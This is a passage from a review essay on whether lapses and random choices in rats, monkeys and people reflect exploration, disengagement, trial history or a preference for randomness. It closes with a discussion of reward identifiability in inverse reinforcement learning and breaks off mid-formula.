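The one-sided changes also don't show that uncertainty drives the lapses, because a softmax rule with a constant temperature predicts them too. Two other comparisons address that question. In the first, the rats heard clicks at varying rates while the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help. These "neutral" trials were as noticeable as ordinary trials with both senses, and a rat had to attend to the stimulus to know which kind it was, so inattention should have produced equal lapse rates on both. The rats lapsed more on the neutral trials, about as often as with clicks alone. This evidence comes from five rats, only three of which had sizeable lapse rates.

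The other comparison used "sure-bet" trials, which made up 6% of the total in the reward experiments. The rat heard a pure tone, and then a light came on at the port with the water. Rats went the wrong way on 0.3% of these trials when the water was on the left and 1.1% when it was on the right. These trials required the same movements to the same ports as the other trials, so clumsiness can explain only a small part of the rats' lapses on the others.

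Changing the reward made no difference to the sure-bet trials either. If a softmax rule with a constant temperature gives 1.1% errors before the reward is cut to 16 μL, it predicts about 4.7% afterward, but the rats made about 1%. A softmax rule can explain both kinds of trial only if its randomness shrinks when the rat is sure of the answer.

Pisupati and colleagues then used a drug to silence either the secondary motor cortex or the posterior striatum on one side of the brain. Lapses increased on trials where the correct port was on the opposite side of the body, whether the rat was using sight, hearing or both. Performance on sure-bet trials did not decline. In 6 of 8 rats with the motor cortex silenced and 7 of 11 with the striatum silenced, the drug's effect was best described as scaling down the value of going to that port. In the others, it was best described as making the movement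 more effortful. These results further support the idea that lapses depend on what the rat expects each action to be worth, but they don't explain why the rat sometimes picks the action worth less.

### Monkeys that break a rule

Exploration should make an animal quicker to notice a change. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two rhesus macaques. On each trial, a monkey chose one of three pictures that differed in colour and shape. Choosing the picture with a particular colour or shape earned juice, and this rule changed without warning after 15 correct choices.

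Ebitz and colleagues use "lapse" slightly differently. They counted an error as a lapse if it came in the last ten trials before a rule change, when the monkey knew the rule well, and the monkey had also departed from the colour or shape of its previous choice. They compared lapses with perseverative errors, in which the monkey stuck with its old colour or shape during the five trials after a rule change.

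Sessions with more lapses tended to have fewer perseverative errors. The correlation was −0.52 over 89 sessions, although it was clear in only one of the monkeys. If tiredness or boredom caused both, they should have increased together. Lapses were also more frequent in sessions with more learning, with a correlation of 0.44 across all 147 sessions.

I would put less weight on the learning result, because the learning score can rise when a monkey only becomes more erratic. The score is the difference between how often a monkey repeats a choice after a reward and after no reward, divided by how often it repeats choices overall. Suppose a monkey repeats 90% of rewarded choices and 30% of unrewarded ones, and earns a reward on 81% of trials. Its score is 0.76. If it becomes more erratic and both repeat rates drop by ten points, its score rises to 0.87, although reward makes the same difference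 as before. This could explain some of the correlation.

Other details are harder to explain as sloppiness. When the monkeys lapsed, they changed only one feature, colour or shape, 1.7 times as often as chance would predict. Changing one feature is more informative because it helps to show which feature earned the last reward. The monkeys also made more errors as a session went on, but the share of errors that looked like lapses fell, whereas fatigue should have raised it.

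Ebitz and colleagues call this "tonic" exploration, meaning that it happens all the time, even when it can't help. Its timing is very much like that of an exploration floor. It differs from ε-greedy in that the monkeys' deviations favoured informative options instead of being spread evenly.

The researchers then let both monkeys give themselves cocaine on five afternoons a week for six to seven weeks, and tested them in the mornings. Cocaine made the monkeys less flexible, raising the share of their errors that were perseverative by 7.7 percentage points. Lapses before a rule change fell by 7.1 points in one monkey and 4.0 in the other, and overall accuracy on the task improved by 3.6 points.

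Both changes fit a drop in exploration. Choices that differed from the previous one in both colour and shape also became rarer, whether or not the previous choice had earned a reward. The researchers had no untreated monkey for comparison, but they checked whether gradual practice could explain the changes and found that it explained little.

In a statistical model of the choices, a monkey is either following a rule or searching for one. After an unrewarded choice, the probability of staying with the current rule rose from 2% to 19% in one monkey and from 4% to 11% in the other. The probability of continuing a search did not change reliably. So the monkeys seem to have explored less because they kept following their rules for longer, not necessarily because exploring had become less attractive to them.

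### Engaged and disengaged animals

Ashwood and colleagues proposed the main rival account in 2022. They used a hidden Markov model to analyse decisions by mice and people, assuming that the subject is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own way of choosing. In the mice they found one engaged state, in which choices followed the stimulus closely, and several in which the animal mostly favoured one side. A state could last for tens or hundreds of trials.

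Average error rates don't show whether a mouse switches between states or chooses at random on some trials. Suppose a mouse is engaged on 80% of trials and makes no errors on the easy ones among them. On another 10% of trials it always goes left, and on the remaining 10% it always goes right. Over the whole session, it errs on 10% of easy trials on each side, exactly as an ε-greedy mouse with ε = 0.2 would. The two mice differ in the order of their errors, which come in runs for the mouse that switches states and are scattered for the ε-greedy one.

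Switching between states might explain Pisupati and colleagues' results. They argue that if disengagement causes lapses, changing one reward should change lapses on both sides. That holds if there is a single disengaged state in which the rat guesses, but it need not hold if there are separate left-favouring and right-favouring states. For example, if a bigger reward on the right halved the time spent in the left-favouring state, and the rat spent that time engaged instead, errors on fast trials would fall from 10% to 5% and errors on slow trials would stay at 10%.

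The sure-bet trials are harder for this explanation to account for. They were mixed in at random, so some would have fallen within any long run of disengaged trials. If a rat was disengaged on 10% of trials and always went left on those, it should have gone left on about 10% of the sure-bet trials with water on the right. The rats did so on about 1%. The explanation can hold only if a light at the port brings the rat back to the task, or if a disengaged rat follows lights anyway. Either is possible, but would need its own evidence.

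The two accounts may be compatible. In Medical Xpress' *Study finds that mice can alternate between different perceptual decision-making strategies* (2022), Ashwood asks whether the states reflect exploration or limited energy for the task. A hidden Markov model can identify when an animal stops following the stimulus, but not why.

Later work shows that "disengaged" can be a misleading label. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* analyses 123 mice in a task where the stimulus appeared more often on one side for a block of trials, and finds two engaged states and two disengaged ones with a strong bias to one side. But the mice performed well, and they used the left-biased strategies mainly in blocks that favoured the left and the right-biased ones mainly in blocks that favoured the right. An observer who ignored the blocks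 would record some of those choices as lapses, even though favouring the more likely side is sensible.

Young zebrafish, by contrast, seem to disengage completely. *Attentional switching in larval zebrafish* attributes most of the fish's poor performance to periods when they appeared to ignore the stimulus and performed at chance. An animal that adjusts its exploration to what it might lose would probably not do this.

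Measurements other than choices may help identify why choices are noisy. *Sequential delay and probability discounting tasks in mice reveal anchoring effects* proposes measuring response times and how much the mice move around. Response times should change with experience if the noise comes from uncertainty, and movement should change if it comes from losing interest in the task.

### Errors left over from the last trial

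A third account needs neither exploration nor disengagement. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, studied 152 rats that listened to clicks on both sides and had to go to the side with more. In their model, the rat adds up evidence from a starting point I until the total reaches +B, and it goes right, or −B, and it goes left. The probability of going right is

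P = (1 − exp(−2μ(B + I)/σ²)) / (1 − exp(−4μB/σ²)),

where μ is the strength of the evidence for the right and σ² is the noise. Past choices and rewards move the starting point.

With B = 1, σ² = 1 and strong evidence for the right (μ = 2), a rat that starts at 0 chooses wrongly 1.8% of the time. If its last few trials have moved the start to −0.5, the error rate rises to 13.5%, and if they have moved it to +0.5, the rate falls to 0.2%. A rat that starts at −0.5 and +0.5 equally often has an average error rate of 6.9%. If all the trials were pooled, this would look like a lapse rate, although the rat never stopped listening and never chose at random. Unlike true lapses, these errors would shrink toward zero as the evidence got stronger.

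Adding the moving start improved the fit for 147 of the 152 rats. Gupta and colleagues estimate that recent history affected about 17% of lapses on average, so most lapses could still have another cause. In a separate experiment with six rats, errors were faster than correct choices, as expected if many errors began close to the wrong threshold.

Gupta and colleagues' model also predicts more apparent lapses when the senses are noisier, a pattern that Pisupati and colleagues had taken as a sign of exploration. It explains the water experiments less well. If a larger reward on the right only moved the starting point to the right, errors on slow trials should have become more common, but they did not. Gupta and colleagues tried versions in which the remaining lapses came from motor error or from inattention, and the two versions fitted almost equally well. Neither version includes a rate of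 random choices that rises with uncertainty, so the comparison does not test Pisupati and colleagues' model.

A better test would change the reward at one port and follow the same animals trial by trial. This would show whether the extra errors come in long runs, depend on the last few rewards, or do neither. Pisupati and colleagues suggest a similar experiment.

### Exploring for water

Even if the exploration model is right, it describes instrumental exploration, in which the rat risks a drop of water now for the chance of more later. A well-trained rat in a task with fixed rules has nothing left to learn, but Pisupati and colleagues suggest that animals adapted to a changing world may keep expecting change. Exploration based on that mistaken expectation is still instrumental, because the rat is exploring to get water.

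The sure-bet trials count against a simple liking for variety. A rat with that preference should have tried the wrong port there too, since it would have lost the same amount of water as on any other easy trial, but the rats hardly ever did. A rat that valued information for its own sake is harder to rule out, because a lit port leaves it nothing to find out. To distinguish that rat from one exploring to get water, experimenters would need an equivalent of the last-pass test, when information can no longer help the rat get more water.

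The monkeys came closer to that situation, because the juice stopped when a rule changed. A monkey could have followed its rule until then without missing anything, but the monkeys still deviated. Ebitz and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured constant exploration because the animal then doesn't have to work out at every step whether exploring is worthwhile. If so, evolution set the monkeys' exploration rate much as a designer sets ε, and their lapses in stable periods are better evidence of a built-in rate than of an intrinsic motivation to explore.

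## People: random choice, novelty seeking and activity without reward

Experimenters can explain the rules to people, show them how many choices remain and ask them afterwards why they chose as they did. But they can't turn off a person's random choices the way they can set an agent's ε to zero, so they need tasks in which random choice, novelty seeking and interest in an activity lead to different behaviour.

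### A tree with small apples

In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (Dubois, Habicht and colleagues, 2021), 60 people picked apples from trees on a screen and earned a larger cash bonus for larger apples. Sizes ranged from 2 to 10, and apples from the same tree were similar in size. Before choosing, people saw some apples that had already come from the trees, and these stayed on the screen so nobody had to remember them.

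Each trial offered three of these four kinds of tree:

| Tree | Apples shown beforehand | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | three | ordinary |
| Less known | one | ordinary |
| New | none | ordinary |
| Bad | one, the smallest on screen | lower than the others |

Choices of the bad tree help to isolate ε. When people ignore everything on the screen, they pick each tree a third of the time, so if they do this on 12% of trials (ε = 0.12), they pick the bad tree in 4% of the trials that include it. Other strategies rarely lead to that choice, because softmax choice favours trees that are nearly as good as the best, and a bonus for uncertainty or novelty makes the new tree more attractive than the bad one.

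Everyone also faced each set of trees twice. A person who would always pick the same tree at ε = 0 would repeat their choice about 85% of the time at ε = 0.12. How often people repeat a choice is a less specific measure of ε than how often they pick the bad tree, because other kinds of random choice also make people inconsistent.

The new tree, which shows no apples, separates novelty seeking from uncertainty seeking. An uncertainty bonus would be largest for the new tree, smaller for a tree showing one apple, and smallest for a tree showing three. A novelty bonus applies only to the new tree.

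Dubois and colleagues fitted 12 models to the choices. The best one combined Thompson sampling, or acting on a plausible random guess, with both of the simpler strategies:

P(tree) = (1 − ε) × P(tree under Thompson sampling) + ε/3,

where the new tree's value includes a novelty bonus η. To check that the task could separate these quantities, they simulated 16,384 artificial choosers with known settings and fitted the model to their choices. The fitted settings matched the true ones well.

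That check shows that the method works for choosers who follow the model, but real people may not follow it. The model correctly predicted 55% of the choices held back from fitting, compared with 33% for guessing, and some of the behaviour it can't explain may end up in the estimate of ε.

### One apple or six

In half the trials people picked one apple, and in the other half they picked six from the same three trees. The experimenters compared the single pick with the first of the six, because people had seen the same apples before each of these picks. A person with only one pick can't use what they learn from it, as in the last-pass test for simulated agents, so instrumental exploration should be rarer in the one-pick trials. Exploration caused by a fixed floor would be equally common in both conditions.

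People chose the bad tree more often on the first of six picks, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.049). A difference at least this large would appear in about one experiment in twenty if the number of picks had no effect. The other two measures of random choice, the fitted ε (p = 0.166) and the consistency of repeated choices (p = 0.253), did not differ reliably between the conditions overall.

Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, tested whether the difference was real in a much larger online study of 580 people. They registered their predictions in advance and used nearly the same task.

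| Average | Only one pick | First of six picks |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the new tree | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Choices of the bad tree | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Fitted ε | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| Fitted novelty bonus, in apple size | 1.92 | 2.88 |

All four differences had p-values below 0.001. People therefore adjust their rate of random choice, which a fixed floor can't explain. But about three-quarters of the six-pick rate remained when people had only one pick and information was useless to them. That remainder could be a floor, carelessness or a habit from tasks where exploring is useful. Part of it could also come from the fitting, because ε can't be negative, so errors in estimating a true rate of zero can only raise the average.

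How often people choose the bad tree is also an imperfect measure of ε. With three trees on the screen, an ε of 0.099 accounts for choosing the bad tree in at most 3.3% of trials, but people chose it in 3.9%. The rest must come from Thompson sampling, which occasionally produces a high guess for the bad tree. In the fitted model, the uncertainty behind those guesses also rose when people had six picks.

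People might also be less careful with the first of six picks than with their only pick, although a small apple reduced the bonus by the same amount in both conditions. Dubois and colleagues argue against carelessness as an explanation, partly because careless mistakes should be unusually fast or variable in timing, and they found no difference in response times.

The novelty bonus is hard to interpret. It rises from 1.92 with one pick to 2.88 with five, which fits instrumental exploration, since a new tree is more worth trying when more picks remain. The 1.92 may be partly an ordinary expectation about apples, though it looks like an intrinsic reward for novelty. In the 2021 experiment, the model estimated that people expected an average of 3.2 from a tree before seeing any of its apples, and the average bonus was about 2.6. Their sum, 5.8, is close to the 5.5 that new trees averaged. The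 model could therefore fit a large bonus to someone who had no liking for novelty and simply expected a new tree to be typical.

### Lowering random choice with a drug

Dubois and colleagues also gave 20 of their participants propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a signalling chemical in the brain. Another 20 took amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors, and the rest took a placebo.

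The propranolol group chose the bad tree less often than the placebo group (p = 0.005), repeated their choices more consistently (p = 0.001) and had a lower fitted ε (p = 0.002). They did not differ reliably from the other groups in how often they chose the new tree or in their novelty bonuses. Amisulpride had no clear effect on either random or novelty-driven exploration.

This is about as close as an experiment on people comes to a floor-removal test. The drug reduced one kind of deviation and had no detectable effect on the other, with 20 people per group. That would be surprising if both came from a general tendency to try things. The result is also better supported than the comparison of one and six picks in the same experiment, because all three measures of random choice agree.

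Dubois and Hauser also found that people who scored higher on a standard impulsivity questionnaire had a higher ε, but not a reliably larger novelty bonus. The correlation with ε was 0.171, or 0.117 after correcting for age and IQ, so impulsivity accounts for between 1% and 3% of the variation in ε. The link was clearest for questions about acting without thinking. More impulsive people chose at random more often in both conditions, and they increased that rate about as much as others did when they had six picks.

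These results don't depend much on how the more sophisticated choices are modeled. The task could not fully distinguish Thompson sampling from a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the two models gave similar estimates of each person's ε, with correlations of 0.87 when people had one pick and 0.85 when they had six. For the novelty bonus, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.72.

### Puzzles after the pay stops

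The apple task rewards every choice, whereas psychologists who study intrinsic motivation often remove the reward to see what people keep doing. Their standard measure, the free-choice measure, is the time a person spends on an activity when they are alone, believe nobody is watching, have other activities available and receive nothing for continuing.

Edward Deci introduced it in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), which reports two laboratory experiments with 24 students each and a field experiment with eight. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the design. In the first experiment, students came to three sessions and assembled blocks into shapes shown in pictures. Partway through a session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines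 or do something else, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles.

Half the students earned $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session. The others never received or expected any money. Before the third session, the experimenter told the paid group that the budget had run out.

If pay and interest simply add up, as extrinsic and intrinsic rewards do in the formula for curious agents, the paid students should have returned to their original level once the pay stopped. Deci predicted they would fall below it because they would have come to see the puzzles as something they did for money. The paid group's free-choice time did fall relative to the unpaid group's between the first and third sessions, but the difference was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues call the experiment quite underpowered by modern standards.

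In the field experiment, Deci took faster work as a sign of interest, which is a weaker measure because a person can also work quickly in order to leave early. Two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper, and one team received 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the unpaid team continued to get faster, while the team that had been paid improved little.

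Later experiments provide better evidence. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for completing a task, like Deci's dollar per puzzle, lowered later free-choice activity by 0.36 standard deviations on average. Rewards for taking part lowered it by 0.40, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33.

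Cameron and Pierce disputed that rewards do this kind of damage. Their 1994 meta-analysis found the effect minimal and largely unimportant for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) reply in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that the earlier analysis was seriously flawed. They are defending their own theory, so their reply alone doesn't settle the dispute.

### Persistence without interest

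Even a large, reliable effect on free-choice time would not show what that time measures. Ryan, Koestner and Deci themselves objected that people may persist for reasons other than interest. For example, a student who has just failed a puzzle might keep working on it to prove they can solve it. Because the break came mid-session, a student who wanted to do well could also have used it to practise for the remaining puzzles.

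One check is to ask people how interesting they found the activity. In the 1999 meta-analysis, rewards for taking part lowered self-reported interest by 0.15 standard deviations and completion rewards lowered it by 0.17, in each case less than half the effect on free-choice activity. We would expect these gaps if free-choice time reflects other motives as well as interest, though questionnaires may also be less sensitive.

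The free-choice measure rules out some of the explanations that apply to simulated agents. A student who works on a puzzle for several minutes has to make many connected moves, which independent random choices would almost never produce. Pay can't explain the activity in the third session, because the students didn't expect to be paid.

But the students also gave up no pay by choosing the puzzles over the magazines. Their choice shows which unpaid activity they preferred, whereas the functional definition of a preference requires giving up some extrinsic reward. The experimenters could test for this by paying students a few cents a minute to read the magazines. The amount needed to draw them away from the puzzles would show roughly how much the puzzles were worth to them, but it wouldn't distinguish interest from a wish to prove themselves.

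### Choosing to be random

Some people prefer to choose at random, so random choice and preference are not always rival explanations. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid one of four amounts, in tokens worth five cents each, depending on the roll of a four-sided die.

The students first answered ten such questions several times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Later they answered seven of them three times in a row, after the experimenters told them about the repeats. In the first part, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and in the second part, 71% still did.

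People who choose at random because they make mistakes, or because their tastes shift during the session, should have little reason to change an answer within seconds. The students weren't exploring for information either, because they learned no results until the end. They received money for only one randomly chosen round from these two parts, so choosing each lottery some of the time left it to chance which lottery counted and didn't give them a share of both.

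The students were highly selective about when they did this, as five of the questions show.

| Amounts in lottery A | Amounts in lottery B | Difference in average | Changed answer, repeats spread out | Changed answer, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 98, 98, 98 | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 17, 17, 18, 18 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 6% | not asked |
| 23, 23, 30, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
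| 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
| 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

People evidently don't choose at random at the same fixed rate in every task. With ε = 0.1, close to the average in the apple task, a student would pick the worse lottery 5% of the time and give mixed answers to three repeats of a question about 14% of the time, even on the easiest questions. Across the six questions with a clearly better answer, an average of about 2% of students gave mixed answers when the repeats were spread out.

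Softmax choice explains the students' answers less well. If all students shared one temperature and cared only about the average payout, a temperature of about 4.2 tokens would make 39% of them give mixed answers to the fourth question in the table. At that temperature, about 75% should also have given mixed answers to the second question, where the averages differ by only half a token, but 6% did. An agent with an entropy bonus also chooses by softmax, so it would differ from the students in the same way. The students varied their answers when each lottery was better in some respects and worse in others.

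### Paying for a coin flip

In one of the spread-out repeats, students could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin to choose between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of them paid at least once. On the hard questions 24% paid, compared with 8% on the easy ones and 4% on those where one lottery was better or equal at every point. The lower figures give some idea of how many students might have chosen the coin by mistake.

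Standard expected-utility theory can't explain the payment. It values a coin flip between A and B at

½U(A) + ½U(B),

which is never more than the larger of U(A) and U(B). Someone who prefers A should take A and keep the token, and someone with no preference should take either.

Agranov and Ortoleva use a different model, in which a person is unsure how to value the lotteries and judges each option by its least favourable valuation. Suppose A is worth 60 tokens and B is worth 40 by one standard, and the reverse by another. The person then scores both lotteries at 40. If a coin flip between them is worth about 50 by either standard, it is still worth about 49 after the fee, so the person pays. This meets the functional definition of a preference, but the person prefers the randomness, not the lottery the coin selects.

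The evidence from changed answers is more open to dispute than the evidence from the coin because, as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, it assumes that tastes stay the same between repeats. If a person's tastes shifted each time, even on a question they knew was identical, they would change their answers without wanting to be random. But such a person would have a definite favourite at each moment and would never pay for the coin. In a questionnaire at the end, 79% of the students who had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so on purpose, often mentioning hedging or diversification.

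Later experiments found the same tendency by other methods. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) cites an experiment in which 53% of people let a free coin flip decide. Wording seems to matter, since fewer than 10% of choices in another experiment went to a random draw labelled "I am not sure what to choose". In a third study, people made the same choice 20 times, and those who mixed their answers in one kind of problem tended to mix them in others.

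In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva varied the price more systematically. People chose between a fixed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could also choose a random mixture of the two. On average, they wanted to randomise for every fixed sum between $5.30 and $12. If they had randomised only when they found the two options equally good, the range should have been much narrower.

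Agranov and Ortoleva accept that mistakes and changing tastes also cause inconsistent choices. The preference for randomness may not extend to losses. In early results they cite, the same people who liked to randomise over gains disliked randomising over losses. Neither an ε floor nor an entropy bonus would produce that difference. The randomness from an entropy bonus depends only on how far apart the values are, not on whether they are positive or negative.

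## Inferring rewards from behaviour: when several explanations fit the same record

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an agent's behaviour to try to work out which reward the agent was pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and produces the behaviour. Researchers use the inverse method to study animals, and to train machines from demonstrations when a task's reward is hard to write down. The question about the empty room is, in its most general form, a problem of this kind, because an agent that values the room has a different reward from one that goes there only because of an exploration floor.

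Any reward that reproduces an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate the agent. But predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment requires knowing the specific reward it faces, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

The inference also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three standard models, none of which includes a floor on exploration. The agent may act optimally, choose actions by a softmax over the optimal policy's values, or maximise its reward plus an entropy bonus.

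### Ninety-five to five

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B. A pays 1 point more, and the agent picks A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time. At least four explanations fit this record exactly:

- The agent follows an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, and half of its random draws land on B.
- It uses softmax choice with an inverse temperature of 2.94, which makes the odds of A exp(2.94 × 1) ≈ 19 to 1.
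- Its taste fluctuates. On 5% of trials, B is worth more than 1 extra point to it, and it always picks the option it values most at that moment.
- It likes variety, which we can model as an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.34. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this kind of agent as seeking to diversify its actions.

An observer who assumes that the agent acts optimally will instead conclude that B has an intrinsic reward of exactly 1 point, because an optimal agent picks B only if B is as good as A.

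Changing the gap between the two payments is more useful than recording a million more choices, which would only measure the 5% more precisely. The table shows how often the agent should pick B under each explanation once the gap changes. For the third explanation, it assumes that the taste adds 1.5 points to B whenever it occurs.

| Explanation | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
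| Floor, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax choice | 18.7% | 5% | 0.28% |
| Fluctuating taste worth 1.5 points | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Liking for variety | 18.7% | 5% | 0.28% |

If the agent picks B on 0.28% of trials after the gap doubles, a floor of 0.1 can't explain its choices. But softmax choice and a liking for variety predict the same rate as each other at every gap, so this test can't tell them apart.

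As with the two closed rooms, we can separate these explanations by letting the agent first choose which options it will have. Suppose A and B now give the same reward, and the agent picks between a room that offers both and a room that offers only A. A plain softmax agent picks each room half the time. For an agent with the entropy bonus, the room with both options is worth 0.34 × ln 2 ≈ 0.24 points more, so the agent picks it two-thirds of the time. About 55 choices would give us an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

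Even this test can't always distinguish a liking for variety from a fluctuating taste. Suppose an agent's taste adds a random amount to each option's value at every step. The amounts come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with a mean of zero. With the right spread, this agent picks B 5% of the time at a gap of 1 and 0.28% at a gap of 2. It also picks the room with both options two-thirds of the time, because it expects to fancy one of them more once it gets there. The agent has no liking for variety, but its choice probabilities match those of the agent with the entropy bonus in every environment.

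### Any reward fits any behaviour

The earlier test varied how much reward the agent gave up by choosing B, and it assumed that the agent's liking for B stayed the same throughout. Without that assumption, someone could insist that the ε-greedy agent likes B on 5% of trials, and that this liking grows whenever choosing B means giving up more reward. This explanation is far-fetched, but it fits all the data.

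In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer can always construct such explanations. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

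Their proof uses deterministic policies, but it also covers pseudo-random ones if we count the random number as part of the state. The proof assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never came up. In our example, the observer would know the result of every price test in advance.

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

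Results like this usually stop mattering once we prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference isn't enough here, because some absurd explanations are also very simple. They give three, which we can apply to the agent that chooses between A and B:

- **An indifferent agent.** The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and just happens to pick B 5% of the time.
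- **A fully satisfied agent.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The agent wants everything it does, including every choice of B.
- **A perverse agent.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The agent hates everything it does.

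Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The proof has two steps. First, a program for any compatible pair (p, R) becomes a program for π if we add a short instruction to apply p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Second, another short addition turns a program for π into a program for any of the three absurd pairs. These pairs are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

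Suppose the shortest program for π is 10,000 bits long and each addition takes 50 bits. Then every compatible pair needs at least 9,950 bits, and the absurd pairs need at most 10,050.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably determine the sign of the reward either. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, so do reward −R and a planner that reverses the reward's sign before using it. The explanation that an agent likes B and pursues it sensibly therefore has almost the same complexity as the explanation that it dislikes B but pursues it because its planner reverses the sign.

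These results don't show whether the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with arguments about people. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the exact size of this bias and of many others. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so choosing a planner adds information that isn't in the behaviour.

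The conjecture is less convincing for a simple program. If designers wrote an ε-greedy rule and a reward in a few lines, those lines may be the shortest description of the agent's behaviour, and the absurd pairs would need a little extra code. Simplicity could then favour the true explanation, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a 20-bit difference makes the shorter one about a million times more likely. This is harder to argue for a large trained network, whose behaviour also includes errors and habits left over from training.

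### What a wrong reward can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm from not knowing the reward as regret, the difference between the best possible return under the true reward and the return a policy gets. They use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues that for every policy, some possible reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

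Suppose a helper must make one choice between A and B on the agent's behalf, knowing only that each reward lies between −1 and 1. If the helper picks A and the true rewards are −1 for A and 1 for B, the regret is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better. Watching the agent pick A 95% of the time doesn't lower that worst case unless the helper assumes something about the agent's planner.

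Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary extra beliefs normative assumptions. One example is the belief that a liking for B doesn't grow with its price. They remain optimistic that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, could suffice. The positive results on identifying rewards all depend on assumptions like these.

### Choosing where to watch the agent

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its state. They distinguish two reasons why the reward can stay unknown. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best policy in any environment, so no experiment can detect it. They consider this ambiguity superficial. The second is that the agent's behaviour in one environment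 may not show how it ranks two states, which experimenters can solve by observing it in more environments.

Each observed policy π narrows down the possible rewards. If we write the rewards of the states as a list R, then π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that the agent can't gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. A second environment adds more such conditions, and the true reward must satisfy all of them.

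A well-chosen series of environments can quickly narrow the range of possible rewards. Suppose we set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1, and want to know what an empty room is worth to the agent. We let the agent choose between the room and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and otherwise to the worst. If the room is worth 0.3, an optimal agent takes the gamble at q = 0.5, refuses it at 0.25 and takes it at 0.375. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate the room's value to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that a logarithmic number of environments is enough if the experimenter can freely set where each action leads.

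Amin and Singh fix the planner in advance, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to their result. Even so, no number of environments can rule out that an agent is indifferent, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere could behave in any way. Amin and Singh therefore ask for a correct answer only when the agent's reward isn't constant.

An agent with an exploration floor doesn't act optimally, but a designer who knows the floor can correct for it, or remove it by setting ε to zero. With ε = 0.1 and two options, the agent makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, so a series of ten choices has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the designer offers each choice five times and takes the majority, that chance falls to about 1%.

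The designer also has to let the agent keep learning, as in the price test. In tasks with several steps, the agent must not have adapted its policy to its own random actions the way the Sarsa agent at the cliff did. Designers of simulated agents can usually meet these conditions. With rats or people, knowing how often they choose at random wouldn't be enough, since nobody can make them choose optimally the rest of the time.

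### Assuming a known kind of randomness

Cao and colleagues use the agent's randomness as evidence. They assume that it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with a known weight λ, so that how often it picks an action reveals how much it values that action. They prove that the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

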